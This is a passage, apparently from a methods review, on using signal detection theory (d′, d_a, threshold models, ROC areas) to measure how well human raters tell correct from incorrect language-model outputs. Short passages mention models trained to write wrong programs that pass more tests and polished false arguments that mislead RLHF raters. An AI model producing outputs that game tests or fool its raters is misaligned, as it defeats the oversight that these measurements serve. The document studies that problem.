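Miyoshi and colleagues also propose a way to estimate d_a when a study has no confidence ratings, which is to treat fast answers as confident ones. In a study of model outputs, a fast approval would count as the highest step, followed by a slow approval, a slow rejection and a fast rejection. The researcher then builds the ROC and fits the unequal-variance model as with confidence ratings.

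For visual detection, the average d_a was 1.36 from response times and 1.43 from confidence ratings, and the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.88 across people. Estimates of the ratio of the spreads agreed less well, with an average correlation of 0.45. Response times therefore seem better for estimating d_a than for comparing the ratio of the spreads between people.

The method worked poorly for memory tasks, where it gave a lower d_a than confidence ratings did. Response times in those tasks were a much weaker guide to whether an answer was right, perhaps because a long search of memory sometimes succeeds. Miyoshi and colleagues advise against using the method for such tasks. They also suspect that long time limits could make response times less useful, because people have less reason to answer promptly.

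Raters of model outputs may resemble the memory participants more than the visual observers. When raters can run tests, as the programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could, they might reject a program quickly because it crashed at once, but approve another slowly because they checked it thoroughly and became certain. Response times also depend on the length of the output, which training can change. Researchers would need to compare the response-time method with confidence ratings on model outputs before relying on it.

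### Single-point d′ in studies of language models

Researchers still use equal-variance d′ and c from single points. Two papers from 2026 do so to study the behaviour of language models, with no human raters. Readers can estimate the possible error in such papers from the published change in c. On a line with slope s, c = −½[a + (1 + s)·z(F)]. If only the cut-off moves, combining this with the formula for d′ gives

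change in d′ = [2(1 − s)/(1 + s)] × change in c

The multiplier is 0.22 for s = 0.8 and −0.18 for s = 1.2.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested whether seven models yield more readily to users who are right than to users who are wrong. A hit meant giving up a wrong answer for the right one, and a false alarm meant giving up a right answer for a wrong one. When simulated users cited a textbook instead of just disagreeing, c fell in five models and d′ fell in four. Basta and colleagues concluded that the citations made those four models worse at telling correction from manipulation. They acknowledge that they did not test the equal-variance assumption.

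For one of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.2, c fell by 0.93. With s = 0.8, a change in cut-off alone would lower its d′ by 0.21. That would be a large error for a model whose d′ was below 0.9 under every kind of pressure. The drop in d′ for Ministral 3B is harder to explain this way, because its c did not reliably fall. Basta and colleagues could determine whether accuracy really changed by recording graded confidence for each decision.

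The same check is more reassuring for *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), which tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. A hit meant refusing an unsafe request. Average c ranged from 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal to 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering. Average c therefore differed by at most 0.25 between any two kinds of prompt, which would change d′ by less than 0.06 if s were 0.8.

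The average d′ was 2.46 with prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 with prompts that asked for evidence. If the models have similar slopes, s would have to be about 0.4 or lower for the cut-off to explain this whole difference. Unequal variance is therefore unlikely to explain the main finding, that prompts affect the willingness to refuse more than they affect discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth state that their curves assume equal variance and do not come from measurements at several thresholds.

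### When d′ is harmless

The error in comparing two d′ values is the product of 1 − s and the change in z(F), so it is small when either factor is small. If s is 0.95, a change in F from 0.30 to 0.50 shifts d′ by less than 0.03. If s is 0.8, the error stays below 0.05 as long as z(F) changes by less than 0.25, for example when F goes from 0.30 to 0.39. When F is the same in both conditions, researchers can compare the hit rates directly. However, d′ would still depend on the cut-off, so they should not compare it with values from studies where raters were stricter or more lenient.

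A researcher with only approvals and rejections can also calculate the slope at which the conclusion would reverse:

break-even s = [z(H after) − z(H before)] / [z(F after) − z(F before)]

The break-even value is the slope of the line through the two points, not an estimate of the true s. If F rose and both conditions have the same s, discrimination fell when the true s is above this value and improved when it is below.

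For the invented ratings, the break-even value is 0.41/0.52 = 0.78. Published research commonly reports slopes both above and below 0.78, so we cannot tell from the two approval points whether discrimination changed. In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, F rose while H appears to have barely changed, so the break-even value is close to zero and the apparent loss of discrimination holds for almost any plausible slope.

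## Threshold models and other explanations of the curve's shape

The break-even slope, like d′ and d_a, assumes that evidence is graded and follows normal distributions. Some raters' evidence may not fit this assumption. For example, a programmer might run a test, reject the program if it crashes, and otherwise have no idea whether it is correct. *Threshold models* describe raters like this, who either detect an output's status with certainty or guess.

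### The two-high-threshold model

The best-known threshold model comes from research on recognition memory. According to *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words*, a studied word has some probability of putting a person in a "detect old" state, and a new word has some probability of putting them in a "detect new" state. Otherwise the person is uncertain and can do little more than guess. The evidence may still be continuous, but the decision depends only on the state.

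For raters of model outputs, let D_c be the chance of detecting that a correct output is correct, D_i the chance of detecting that an incorrect output is incorrect, and g the chance of approving when guessing. Raters approve a correct output if they detect it, or if they miss it and guess in its favour. They approve an incorrect output only if they miss the error and guess in its favour. Therefore

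H = D_c + (1 − D_c)g

F = (1 − D_i)g

The thresholds are "high" because an output never triggers the wrong kind of detection. Every mistake is a guess.

The second equation gives g = F/(1 − D_i). Putting this into the first gives

H = D_c + [(1 − D_c)/(1 − D_i)] × F

This is a straight line on an ordinary ROC plot. It starts at F = 0 and H = D_c, where raters reject whenever they guess, and ends at F = 1 − D_i and H = 1, where they approve whenever they guess. The area under the ROC is 1 − ½(1 − D_c)(1 − D_i), because the region above the line is a right triangle with legs 1 − D_c and 1 − D_i.

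The two approval points in the invented data fit such a line. With D_c = 0.54 and D_i = 0.23, raising g from 0.39 to 0.65 moves the point from F = 0.30 and H = 0.72 to F = 0.50 and H = 0.84. On this reading, training made the raters more likely to approve when they guessed but did not change their ability to detect correct and incorrect outputs. The normal model with s = 0.8 leads to the same conclusion, although it assumes a very different judgment process.

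Researchers often simplify the model by assuming that D_c and D_i are equal, in which case both equal H − F. Because H − F falls in the invented data, the simplified model shows a loss of discrimination that the full model does not. Assuming equal variance when calculating d′ has the same drawback.

### Why a rating ROC can still bend

If raters gave a 5 to every output they detected as correct and a 1 to every output they detected as incorrect, the points of a rating ROC would also lie on the straight line. The points from the invented ratings clearly don't. But a cautious rater might be certain and still click 4. In *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, McAdoo, Key and Gronlund describe a version of the model by Bröder and colleagues (2013) that allows for this by giving each state its own probabilities for the confidence levels.

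Such a model can reproduce the curved ROC from before training. The table splits the same invented counts into detections and guesses:

| Rating | Correct, detected | Correct, guessed | Incorrect, detected | Incorrect, guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 19 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 11 | 19 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 21 | 17 | 33 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 35 | 25 |
| Total | 106 | 94 | 52 | 148 |

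Here D_c is 106/200 = 0.53 and D_i is 52/200 = 0.26. The guesses follow the same pattern for both kinds of output, as they must if a guessing rater has no information, and about 20% of them are at 5. The model fits perfectly, but this is weak support for it because it uses eight free parameters to match eight independent rates, while the unequal-variance model uses six.

The estimates also depend on which ratings raters may give when they are certain. The table assumes that they never give a 3 to a detected output. Under that assumption, the counts from after training give D_c = 0.62 and D_i = 0.13, which would mean that raters detected half as many errors as before. If raters sometimes give a 3 to a detected error, D_c = 0.54 and D_i = 0.23 fit both conditions almost exactly. The ratings are not enough to determine which assumption is right.

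### Guessing when the tests pass

An invented case shows how badly d′ can mislead when raters guess. A code reviewer runs a few tests and rejects the program if one fails. The tests catch 40% of incorrect programs, so D_i = 0.4. Passing the tests does not establish that a program is correct, so D_c = 0 and the reviewer guesses, accepting the program with probability g. The hit rate is then H = g and the false-alarm rate is F = 0.6g.

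| Chance of approving when guessing (g) | H | F | d′ | D_i | True area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 1.18 | 0.4 | 0.70 |

The reviewer runs the same tests and catches the same errors throughout, but d′ more than doubles. The break-even slope for the first and last rows is 2.05, which is higher than most published slopes, so a researcher who relied on those slopes would wrongly conclude that discrimination had improved.

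d′ can even rise when the reviewer's accuracy falls. Suppose training teaches the model to write incorrect programs that pass more tests, so that D_i falls to 0.2, and the reviewer's g rises from 0.5 to 0.9. F is then 0.72 and H is 0.90. The true area drops from 0.70 to 0.60, but d′ rises from 0.52 to 0.70.

The ratio H/F is a better measure here. It equals 1/(1 − D_i), so it stays at 1.67 in all three rows and falls to 1.25 when the tests catch fewer errors. Researchers drew wrong conclusions about police line-ups from this same ratio. It works here only because the reviewer never detects that a program is correct.

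Graded ratings would also help. If the reviewer reserved the lowest rating for programs that failed a test, the trapezoidal AUC would be 0.70 however the guesses were spread over the other ratings. Even d_a is fairly stable across the three rows, although the evidence is not normally distributed. With the slope of 2.05, it is 0.67, 0.58 and 0.67.

The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run their own tests, but they didn't necessarily guess whenever the tests passed. The apparent loss of discrimination in that task remains under the threshold model. H seems to have barely changed, so if D_c was constant, g was also constant, and the rise in F would have to come from a lower D_i.

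### Straight or curved approvals

A rating ROC can curve simply because people spread the answers they are certain of over several steps of the rating scale. This cannot happen with yes-or-no answers, so psychologists have collected those under several conditions that make people more or less lenient. The ROC points should lie on a straight line if people either detect or guess, and on a curve if their evidence is graded and normally distributed.

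Bröder and Schütz (2009) reanalysed pooled data from 59 memory experiments of this kind. The normal model fitted somewhat better, but the data did not reliably reject the threshold model. They then ran three experiments in which studied words made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the test, and the ROCs were straight.

Dube and Rotello (2012) objected that most of the 59 ROCs had only two points, which any model can fit. Among those with three or more, the normal model with unequal spreads fitted much better. In two new experiments, they varied the share of test items that participants were told had been studied. The second used 77 studied and 77 new items for each stated share, enough to fit individual as well as group data. The resulting ROCs were generally curved.

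According to McAdoo and colleagues, Kellen, Klauer and Bröder replied in 2013 that a better fit is not enough to favour one model over the other. The two models have the same number of free parameters (one for each leniency condition plus two), so AIC and BIC penalize them equally. But one model may still fit a wider range of possible data, which would make its good fit weaker evidence. When Kellen and colleagues used a measure that penalizes this flexibility, individual participants' data favoured a threshold model.

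The penalty matters so much because the two shapes are hard to tell apart. On the curve from the invented data, H is 0.72 at F = 0.30 and 0.92 at F = 0.70. At F = 0.50, a straight line between those points gives H = 0.82, and the curve gives 0.84. With 200 correct outputs, the standard error of that hit rate is about 0.026, which is larger than the gap of 0.02. If the line instead joins the points at F = 0.10 and F = 0.90, the gap in the middle grows to 0.11. To see the difference, researchers have to get people to respond very strictly and very leniently, and people often resist, as in the memory experiment by Levi and colleagues.

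### Tests that don't depend on the curve

Other researchers have looked for predictions they can test without fitting a whole curve. In *Evidence for discrete-state processing in recognition memory*, Province and Rouder (2012) showed people two words, asked which one they had studied, and collected a confidence rating. In some pairs both words were new, so the ratings on those pairs show how people rate their confidence when they can only guess.

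Pairs in which neither word was studied show how people rate their confidence when they guess. Under a threshold model, the ratings for ordinary pairs should be a mixture of this guessing pattern and a fixed pattern for detected words. Studying a word more often should change only the proportions of the mixture. If the evidence is graded, the ratings should instead shift gradually. Province and Rouder concluded that people detect or guess. A study of model outputs could use the same design by occasionally asking raters which of two incorrect programs is correct.

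Kellen and Klauer (2015), in *Signal Detection and Threshold Modeling of Confidence-Rating ROCs*, used data from nine published experiments to test a narrower prediction about studied words that people had wrongly called new. A threshold model implies that people have no information about these words, so their confidence in answering "new" should not depend on how well they had learned them.

If evidence is graded, people should tend to be more confident when they miss poorly learned words than when they miss well-learned ones. Suppose evidence has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 1 for poorly learned words and 2 for well-learned ones. People say "new" when the evidence is below 0.5, and do so with moderate or high confidence when it is below 0. They would then have moderate or high confidence in 51% of their misses for poorly learned words, but only 34% for well-learned ones. Kellen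 and Klauer found that the data were consistent with a threshold model.

A year earlier, the same two researchers had obtained the opposite result with a ranking task. Participants saw one studied word among two or three new ones and ranked them from most to least likely to have been studied. A threshold model implies that when people fail to rank the studied word first, the chance that they rank it second does not depend on how often they studied it. But that chance was higher for words studied three times than for words studied once. McAdoo and Gronlund (2016) found the same with faces.

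This result is stronger evidence against high-threshold models than against threshold models in general. A *low-threshold* model, in which new items can also trigger detection by mistake, fitted the ranking data about as well as the normal model did. Kellen and Klauer suggested that ranking may encourage people to use graded information that they ignore when they rate single items.

McAdoo and colleagues applied Kellen and Klauer's 2015 test in two experiments that used the same task, single words with confidence ratings, but different materials. The ratings matched graded evidence when the new words were similar in meaning to the studied ones ("chair" after studying "table"), and a threshold model when they were dissimilar. They propose that people use whatever kind of evidence is accurate enough for the task. The finding could explain why the earlier results conflict, but it comes from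 comparing two separate experiments, so it needs repeating.

If their proposal also applies to model outputs, raters might either detect an error or guess when errors are blatant, and weigh graded evidence when errors are subtle. Training that removed the blatant errors could then change the curve's shape as well as its height.

More recent evidence challenges the assumption that every mistake is a guess. People who make a mistake quickly tend to do worse on the same items in a later task than people who make it slowly, which suggests that something in memory misled the faster group. *Sometimes memory misleads* tested this effect with confidence ratings and with the two tasks in reverse order, to check that people were not using their own speed as a clue. It concludes that memory sometimes gives systematically misleading signals. The two-high-threshold model does not allow for such signals,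 but a low-threshold model does.

Misleading signals seem even more likely in studies of RLHF, where researchers worry that a polished false argument will persuade raters. The two-high-threshold model could suit a reviewer who relies on tests, but it poorly describes a reader who is convinced that a wrong answer is right.

The dispute in memory research is unresolved, and there appears to be no comparable test for people who judge model outputs. A good fit of either model therefore does not prove that raters think the way that model describes.

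### Lopsided curves from pooled raters

The slope is similarly hard to interpret. *ROC Asymmetry Is Not Diagnostic of Unequal Residual Variance* (Rabe, Lindsay and Kliegl, 2021) proves, and confirms with simulations, that an asymmetric ROC can come from people who all have equal spreads if discrimination and cut-offs vary systematically between people or items.

Pooling raters can produce a slope below 1 even when every rater has equal spreads. Suppose correct and incorrect outputs each have a spread of 1 for every rater, and d′ varies between raters with an average of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.75. If all raters share the same cut-offs, incorrect outputs still have a spread of 1 in the pooled data, but correct outputs have a spread of √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25, because the differences between raters add to the differences between outputs. The pooled ROC is then exactly the line z(H) =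 1.0 + 0.8·z(F) from the invented data, although each rater's own slope is 1.

The pooled slope also depends on how the better raters place their cut-offs:

| Where raters put their cut-offs | Pooled spread, incorrect | Pooled spread, correct | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same distance from the average incorrect output | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Relative to the midpoint between their own two averages | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
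| At the same distance from the average correct output | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

In the last row, better raters are stricter, which makes the incorrect outputs look more variable. These raters discriminate just as well as those in the first row. A researcher who saw only the pooled ratings might wrongly attribute the slope of 0.8 to convoluted correct programs, or the slope of 1.25 to a mixture of blatant and subtle errors.

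If some correct programs are much more convincing than others, correct programs really do differ more in evidence, and a study of outputs may want to include that variation in s. Variation between raters, however, gives no information about the outputs. Rabe and colleagues recommend separating the two sources of variation with ordinal regression, which requires knowing who rated each output.

### Noisy cut-offs

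Raters' cut-offs may also vary randomly from one output to the next, which adds to the spread of both kinds of evidence. This makes discrimination look worse and moves the slope closer to 1. In the invented data, where the spreads are 1 and 1.25, a cut-off that varies with a standard deviation of 1 would change the slope from 0.80 to 0.88 and reduce d_a from 1.10 to 0.83.

The effect is harder to interpret when some cut-offs vary more than others. In *The effects of criterion variability on relative operating characteristics*, Brown and Emmerich (1995) studied people listening for faint sounds. Their results were consistent with more variation in the cut-offs between degrees of "no" than in those between degrees of "yes".

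A lenient cut-off that varies more than the strict one could by itself produce a slope below 1. In one example, correct and incorrect items both have a standard deviation of 1, and d′ is 1.5. The strict cut-off stays at 1, while the lenient one varies around −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The strict cut-off gives z(F) = −1 and z(H) = 0.5. At the lenient cut-off, the combined standard deviation is √2, which gives z(F) = 0.35 and z(H) = 1.41. The line between these points has a slope of 0.68, even though correct and incorrect items have the same spread.

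Ratings can be noisier than the verdicts they accompany. Balakrishnan (1998) compared two conditions, one with a visual signal on half of the trials and the other with a signal on a tenth. According to signal detection theory, only the cut-offs should have differed, so both rating ROCs should have followed the same curve. Instead, they crossed, and each had a peak near the point for the plain verdict. The two verdict points were consistent with a single equal-variance curve with a d′ of 1.5. Noise in the confidence ratings could explain this pattern, just as confidence ratings chosen by coin toss lowered the curve on both sides of the verdict point in the earlier invented example.

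Ratcliff and Starns go further and reject the standard interpretation of zROC slopes. In their model of memory judgements, evidence for each possible rating accumulates at its own rate, and the rating that wins this race becomes the response. The slope therefore reflects the race as well as the spread of evidence. They fitted the model to response times as well as ratings, a harder test than fitting a curve alone.

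### What ratings cannot reveal

Rouder, Pratte and Morey, in *Latent mnemonic strengths are latent*, show that an ROC cannot reveal how widely the hidden evidence varies, even if raters are perfectly steady. They start with two normal distributions with means of 0 and 1.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25. A cut-off at 0.67 gives F = 0.25 and H = 0.745.

If every value x on the evidence scale, including the cut-off, is replaced with e^x, everything that was above the cut-off stays above it, so F and H don't change. The same holds for every other cut-off, so the ROC is identical. But the ratio of the standard deviations changes from 0.8 to 0.11. Another order-preserving transformation gives a ratio of 1.1, which reverses which kind of item varies more. In all three cases the zROC is a straight line with a slope of 0.8, and the cases can't be distinguished with any amount of data.

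Finer rating scales don't settle whether the spreads of evidence are unequal. Mickes, Wixted and Wais (2007) asked people to rate their memory on scales of 20 or 99 points and compared the spread of the ratings directly. On the 20-point scale, they found a ratio of 0.83, close to the 0.8 usually estimated from ROCs. Rouder and colleagues point out that this comparison assumes each step on the scale covers an equal stretch of evidence. They built a model with nearly equal spreads that predicts exactly the same ratings as an unequal-spread model.

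The slope is still useful for describing the curve, and researchers can read both d_a and the area under the fitted curve from the ROC without knowing the true evidence scale. But claiming that incorrect outputs "vary more" also requires assuming that evidence is normally distributed on the scale that matters. Rouder and colleagues suggest relying on order instead, such as whether one ROC lies above another everywhere or the two cross. If the curve from before training were higher at every false-alarm rate, the conclusion that raters had become worse at discriminating would not depend on any assumption about the evidence scale.

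### Shifting leniency on purpose

A study can test its measures before using them to compare training conditions. The researcher randomly divides one set of outputs between two conditions whose instructions differ only in how lenient they encourage raters to be. The instructions might say that 20% of the outputs are correct in one condition and 80% in the other. Or raters could lose more money for approving an incorrect output in one condition, and more for rejecting a correct output in the other. Since all the outputs come from the same model, a good measure of discrimination should stay the same across the two conditions.

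| What stays constant | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|
| d′ | Normal evidence with equal spreads |
| d_a but not d′ | Normal evidence with unequal spreads |
| D_c and D_i, with approvals on a straight line | Raters detect or guess |
| None of these | The instructions changed more than leniency |

Two levels of leniency are enough to show whether d′ is constant, and ratings collected at each level can supply the slope for d_a. Checking whether the approval rates lie on a straight line requires at least three levels. With m levels there are 2m rates, and the threshold model and the unequal-variance model each have m + 2 free parameters. That leaves m − 2 degrees of freedom for testing either model, which is zero with two levels and three with five. The researcher should plot the yes/no verdicts as well as the rating curves, because the ratings may be noisier.

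Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran this kind of test on language models. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The prompts stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Laubrock measured confidence by how much more probable "AI" was than "human" as the model's answer. He calculated discrimination from the area under the ROC as √2 × z(AUC), which is called d_a here.

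Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the cut-off (c) towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so c could not move. Discrimination changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 28 comparisons, far more than chance would produce if discrimination were constant. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, the cut-off moved reliably every time, while discrimination changed reliably in only three.

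The stated share thus mainly affected the cut-off, as signal detection theory predicts, but the discrimination measure was only approximately constant. Changing the prompt alone shifted it by 0.14, which is large enough to matter given that post-training lowered it by an average of 0.34. Laubrock therefore compared base and post-trained models only on identical prompts.

If a stated share raised the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text, the order of the texts and the area under the curve would not change. In the models' graded answers, the shift was nearly uniform for the base models but varied much more between texts for the post-trained models, which can change the order of the texts and therefore discrimination.

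Human raters can also respond to a call for strictness by working harder. A reviewer who hears that most programs are wrong may write more tests, which raises D_i as well as lowering g. Recording how long raters spend and which tests they run would help separate the two effects. Giving everyone the same fixed set of test results would prevent extra testing, but would make the task less like ordinary code review.

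## Comparing training conditions by area under the curve

Researchers can calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC) without deciding whether raters weigh graded evidence or detect and guess. The trapezoidal version depends only on the order of the ratings and uses every cut-off instead of one. These are reasons to prefer it to d′ for comparing training conditions, but it can also show a change in accuracy when none occurred.

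### The chance of ranking a pair correctly

Since the area is the chance that a random correct output gets a higher rating than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half, a rater who gives everything a 3 gets 0.5, the value for chance. The 40,000 pairs in each condition of the invented data divide as follows:

| Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output rated higher | 26,930 | 23,830 |
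| Equal ratings | 6,900 | 10,680 |
| Incorrect output rated higher | 6,170 | 5,490 |
| Trapezoidal AUC | 0.760 | 0.729 |

The treatment of ties matters on a short scale. With no credit for ties, the areas would be 0.67 and 0.60. Someone who rated at random and used all five steps equally often would score 0.40 instead of 0.50.

The area under the curve depends only on the order of the ratings, so renaming the steps of the scale doesn't change it. The area also stays the same if raters become more generous, as long as they keep the outputs in the same order and the scale has enough steps to distinguish them.

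The area is also the average hit rate when every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1 counts equally. This is one of several interpretations that Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) list in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*. An area of 0.78 means that raters would approve 78% of correct outputs on average if their false-alarm rate were equally likely to fall anywhere in that range.

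Unlike d′, the area under the complete ROC curve does not depend on where raters set their cut-off, even when the evidence distributions have unequal variances. But researchers observe only a few points on the curve, and the trapezoidal area depends on where those points are.

### When the strict end has no points

In the invented data, the trapezoidal AUC falls from 0.760 to 0.729 after training, although both sets of ratings follow the same curve, which has an area of 0.783. The table of pairs shows that raters put fewer pairs in the wrong order after training (5,490) than before (6,170). The AUC still falls because lenient raters gave so many outputs a 5, which increased the number of ties.

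Dividing the area at F = 0.30 shows where the loss occurs:

| Range of F | Under the smooth curve | Straight lines, before | Straight lines, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.30 | 0.159 | 0.140 | 0.108 |
| 0.30 to 1 | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.621 |

To the right of F = 0.30, the ROCs for the two conditions match each other and nearly match the smooth curve. To the left, the ROC from before training has a point at F = 0.15, but the ROC from after training has none, because those raters accepted 30% of incorrect outputs even at their strictest rating. A single straight line from (0, 0) to F = 0.30 therefore replaces the most curved part of the after-training ROC.

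Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, studied this error in 36 simulations, each with 100,000 artificial participants who rated 50 correct and 50 incorrect items. The evidence was normally distributed, with s at either 1 or 0.8 and the two averages either 0.5 or 2 apart. Participants were strict, neutral or lenient, and their scales had 6, 10 or 101 steps. The trapezoidal rule tended to underestimate the area, and longer scales generally reduced the error. The rule did poorly when lenient participants discriminated weakly and s was 0.8. A curve with that slope bends most at the strict end, where lenient participants produce few or no points.

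The published settings are enough to work out the expected areas for weak discrimination and s = 0.8, where the true area is 0.623:

| Participants | Steps | Expected trapezoidal AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 0.620 |
| Neutral | 6 | 0.612 |
| Lenient | 6 | 0.600 |
| Lenient | 101 | 0.601 |

Changing from strict to lenient participants lowers the area under the curve by 0.02, even though the evidence is the same. Adding 95 steps to the rating scale recovers almost none of that area. In these simulations, the lenient participants' strictest cut-off stayed at the average correct item however long the scale was, so the extra steps only added points to the part of the curve that already had some.

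Leaving ties out of the count does not solve the problem. Psychologists do this when they calculate gamma, a common measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy. Without ties, gamma is twice the area minus 1. In the invented data, the correct output has the higher rating in 81% of untied pairs both before and after training. The agreement is reassuring, but both figures are above the true 78%, and the error depends on the scale. Higham and Higham describe an imaginary student with 30 right and 20 wrong answers whose confidence they group into ten, five or two steps. The same 50 judgements then give these results:

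| Steps | Trapezoidal AUC | Share of untied pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.938 | 0.952 |
| 5 | 0.930 | 0.957 |
| 2 | 0.842 | 0.966 |

With fewer steps, the trapezoidal area falls and the share of untied pairs rises. In the simulations, gamma calculated from the trapezoidal area was closer to the true value in 31 of 36 cases. Four of the five exceptions combined lenient participants with unequal spreads, as in the invented data.

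### How the area performs on real ratings

Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, compared several measures on data from four people who judged line lengths and rated their confidence from 1 to 100 with a slider. They did the task under neutral conditions and again when one of the two lengths was more common or carried larger rewards and penalties. Kornbrot recommends area measures but warns against comparing trapezoidal areas between conditions with different numbers of responses. The invented data show that equal numbers are not enough to make these areas comparable, since both conditions in that example have five steps.

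One argument for area measures was that A′, the area estimated from a single point, varied less across cut-offs than d′. For one person, d′ was 83% lower at the worst cut-off than at the plain verdict, while A′ was only 32% lower. But chance performance gives an A′ of 0.5, and this person's A′ at the plain verdict was 0.71, so a 32% drop takes it to chance. Kornbrot acknowledges that the limited range of A′ might explain its apparent stability.

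Kornbrot also found that discrimination was almost the same whether measured at the plain verdict or from the whole curve, and concluded that confidence ratings bring no gain in accuracy. The four people differed so much, with d′ from about 0.6 to 2.5, that almost any measure would have ranked them in the same order. A study of training has to detect much smaller differences. For one of the four people, two measures changed in opposite directions between the two conditions, with A′ falling from 0.71 to 0.70 and the trapezoidal area rising from 0.64 to 0.67.

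### Repairing the comparison

Several repairs remove the false drop from the invented data:

| Repair | Before | After | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a stricter top step | 0.760 | 0.761 | Raters use the new step |
| Compare trapezoidal areas from F = 0.30 to 1 only | 0.620 | 0.621 | The strict end doesn't matter for the question |
| Fit the binormal AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 | Evidence is normal, even where there are no points |
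| Calculate d_a | 1.10 | 1.10 | The same as for the binormal AUC |

The first row applies if the new step splits the 5s given after training and adds the point at F = 0.15 and H = 0.57. A label such as "certain enough to stake money on it" might achieve this. More steps in the middle of the scale would not help. Higham and Higham suggest a slider without numbers, because people offered a scale from 0 to 100 tend to answer in tens and very long scales can be less reliable. But lenient raters can cluster at the right-hand end of a slider as easily as at 5.

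The binormal AUC relies on the normal model to fill in the missing part of the curve. If we assume only that the true curve never bends upwards, it must lie on or above the straight line from (0, 0) to the strictest point after training, and on or below the line through the two strictest points extended back to F = 0. The area after training could then be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.81, and the normal model gives 0.78. The area would be 0.73 if the raters' 5s contain no further information, and 0.81 if raters detect 54% of correct outputs with certainty and otherwise guess.

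In Kornbrot's data, the estimated ratio of spreads depended on the assumed distribution. With normal distributions, the ratio averaged 0.79 and was below 1 in all eight cases (four people in two conditions). With logistic distributions, which have a similar bell shape but heavier tails, it averaged 0.99. The two models fitted about equally well.

The binormal AUC is Φ(d_a/√2), so it always ranks conditions in the same order as d_a. However, when raters are close to perfect, a loss is easier to see in d_a than in the AUC. A drop in d_a from 2 to 1 lowers the area from 0.92 to 0.76, but a drop from 4 to 3 lowers it only from 0.998 to 0.983.

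Higham and Higham prefer the trapezoidal rule when the shape of the evidence distributions is unknown, though they accept that the binormal area is more accurate if the distributions are normal. Researchers studying model outputs can report both. If the trapezoidal AUC drops and the binormal AUC doesn't, they should first check whether the strictest points have moved to the right.

### Curves that cross

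Two conditions can differ even when their areas are equal and measured perfectly. For example, both might have an area of 0.78, but evidence varies more for correct outputs in the first (s = 0.7) and more for incorrect outputs in the second (s = 1.4).

| F | H when s = 0.7 | H when s = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

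Raters strict enough to approve only 10% of incorrect outputs would approve 52% of correct outputs in the first condition and 32% in the second. Above F = 0.29, raters in the second condition would approve more correct outputs at the same F. The two areas are equal only because these opposite advantages cancel out. If training turned the first curve into the second, the area would stay the same, and reporting it alone would hide the change.

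The *partial area* is the area under the curve over a chosen range of false-alarm rates. From F = 0 to 0.20, it is 0.098 for the first curve and 0.061 for the second. Dividing by the width of 0.20 gives average hit rates of 49% and 30% over that range. The comparison from F = 0.30 upwards in the table of repairs also uses partial areas, so it needed no assumption about the strict end of the curve, which has no data points.

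Partial areas are common in research on police line-ups because the curves stop early. A line-up contains one suspect and several fillers, people known to be innocent. If an innocent suspect stands among five equally plausible fillers, a witness who always picks someone at random will pick the suspect one time in six. F therefore ends near 0.17 instead of 1, and researchers compare procedures over the range of F that all the curves cover.

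Critics object that many of the mistaken choices in a line-up fall on fillers, so a line-up can have a larger partial area than a single photograph even if witnesses' memories discriminate no better. The result can also depend on where the researcher ends the range, especially when one procedure makes witnesses less willing to choose anyone. Defenders reply that police need to know which procedure gives more correct identifications for the same rate of mistaken ones, whatever the reason. They treat how well memory itself discriminates as a separate question, better answered by fitting a model.

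The defenders make a reasonable argument about policy, but they concede that a partial area measures a whole procedure. Raters who judge single outputs have no fillers, so only the objection about the range applies to them. That objection is serious because, for the two crossing curves, a range from 0 to 0.20 favours the first condition and a range from 0.30 to 1 favours the second. Researchers should therefore choose the range before they see the ratings, based on the false-alarm rates they could tolerate in use.

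Comparing hit rates at one fixed F is simpler still. In the invented data, both conditions have a point at F = 0.30, and H is 0.72 in each. At F = 0.50, a straight line between the neighbouring points gives H = 0.836 before training, and the observed value after training is 0.84. Such a comparison depends mostly on the ratings near one cut-off, so it is less precise than comparing areas. It also requires observed points near the chosen F. Neither condition has one near F = 0.10, so any comparison there would depend on the fitted curve.

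### Hand's objection to the area

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, mentions crossing curves as a known weakness of AUC, then raises one he considers much more serious, which concerns the costs of the two kinds of mistake.

Let q be the share of outputs that are correct, c the cost of approving an incorrect output and 1 − c the cost of rejecting a correct one. The average cost per output is

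c(1 − q)F + (1 − c)q(1 − H)

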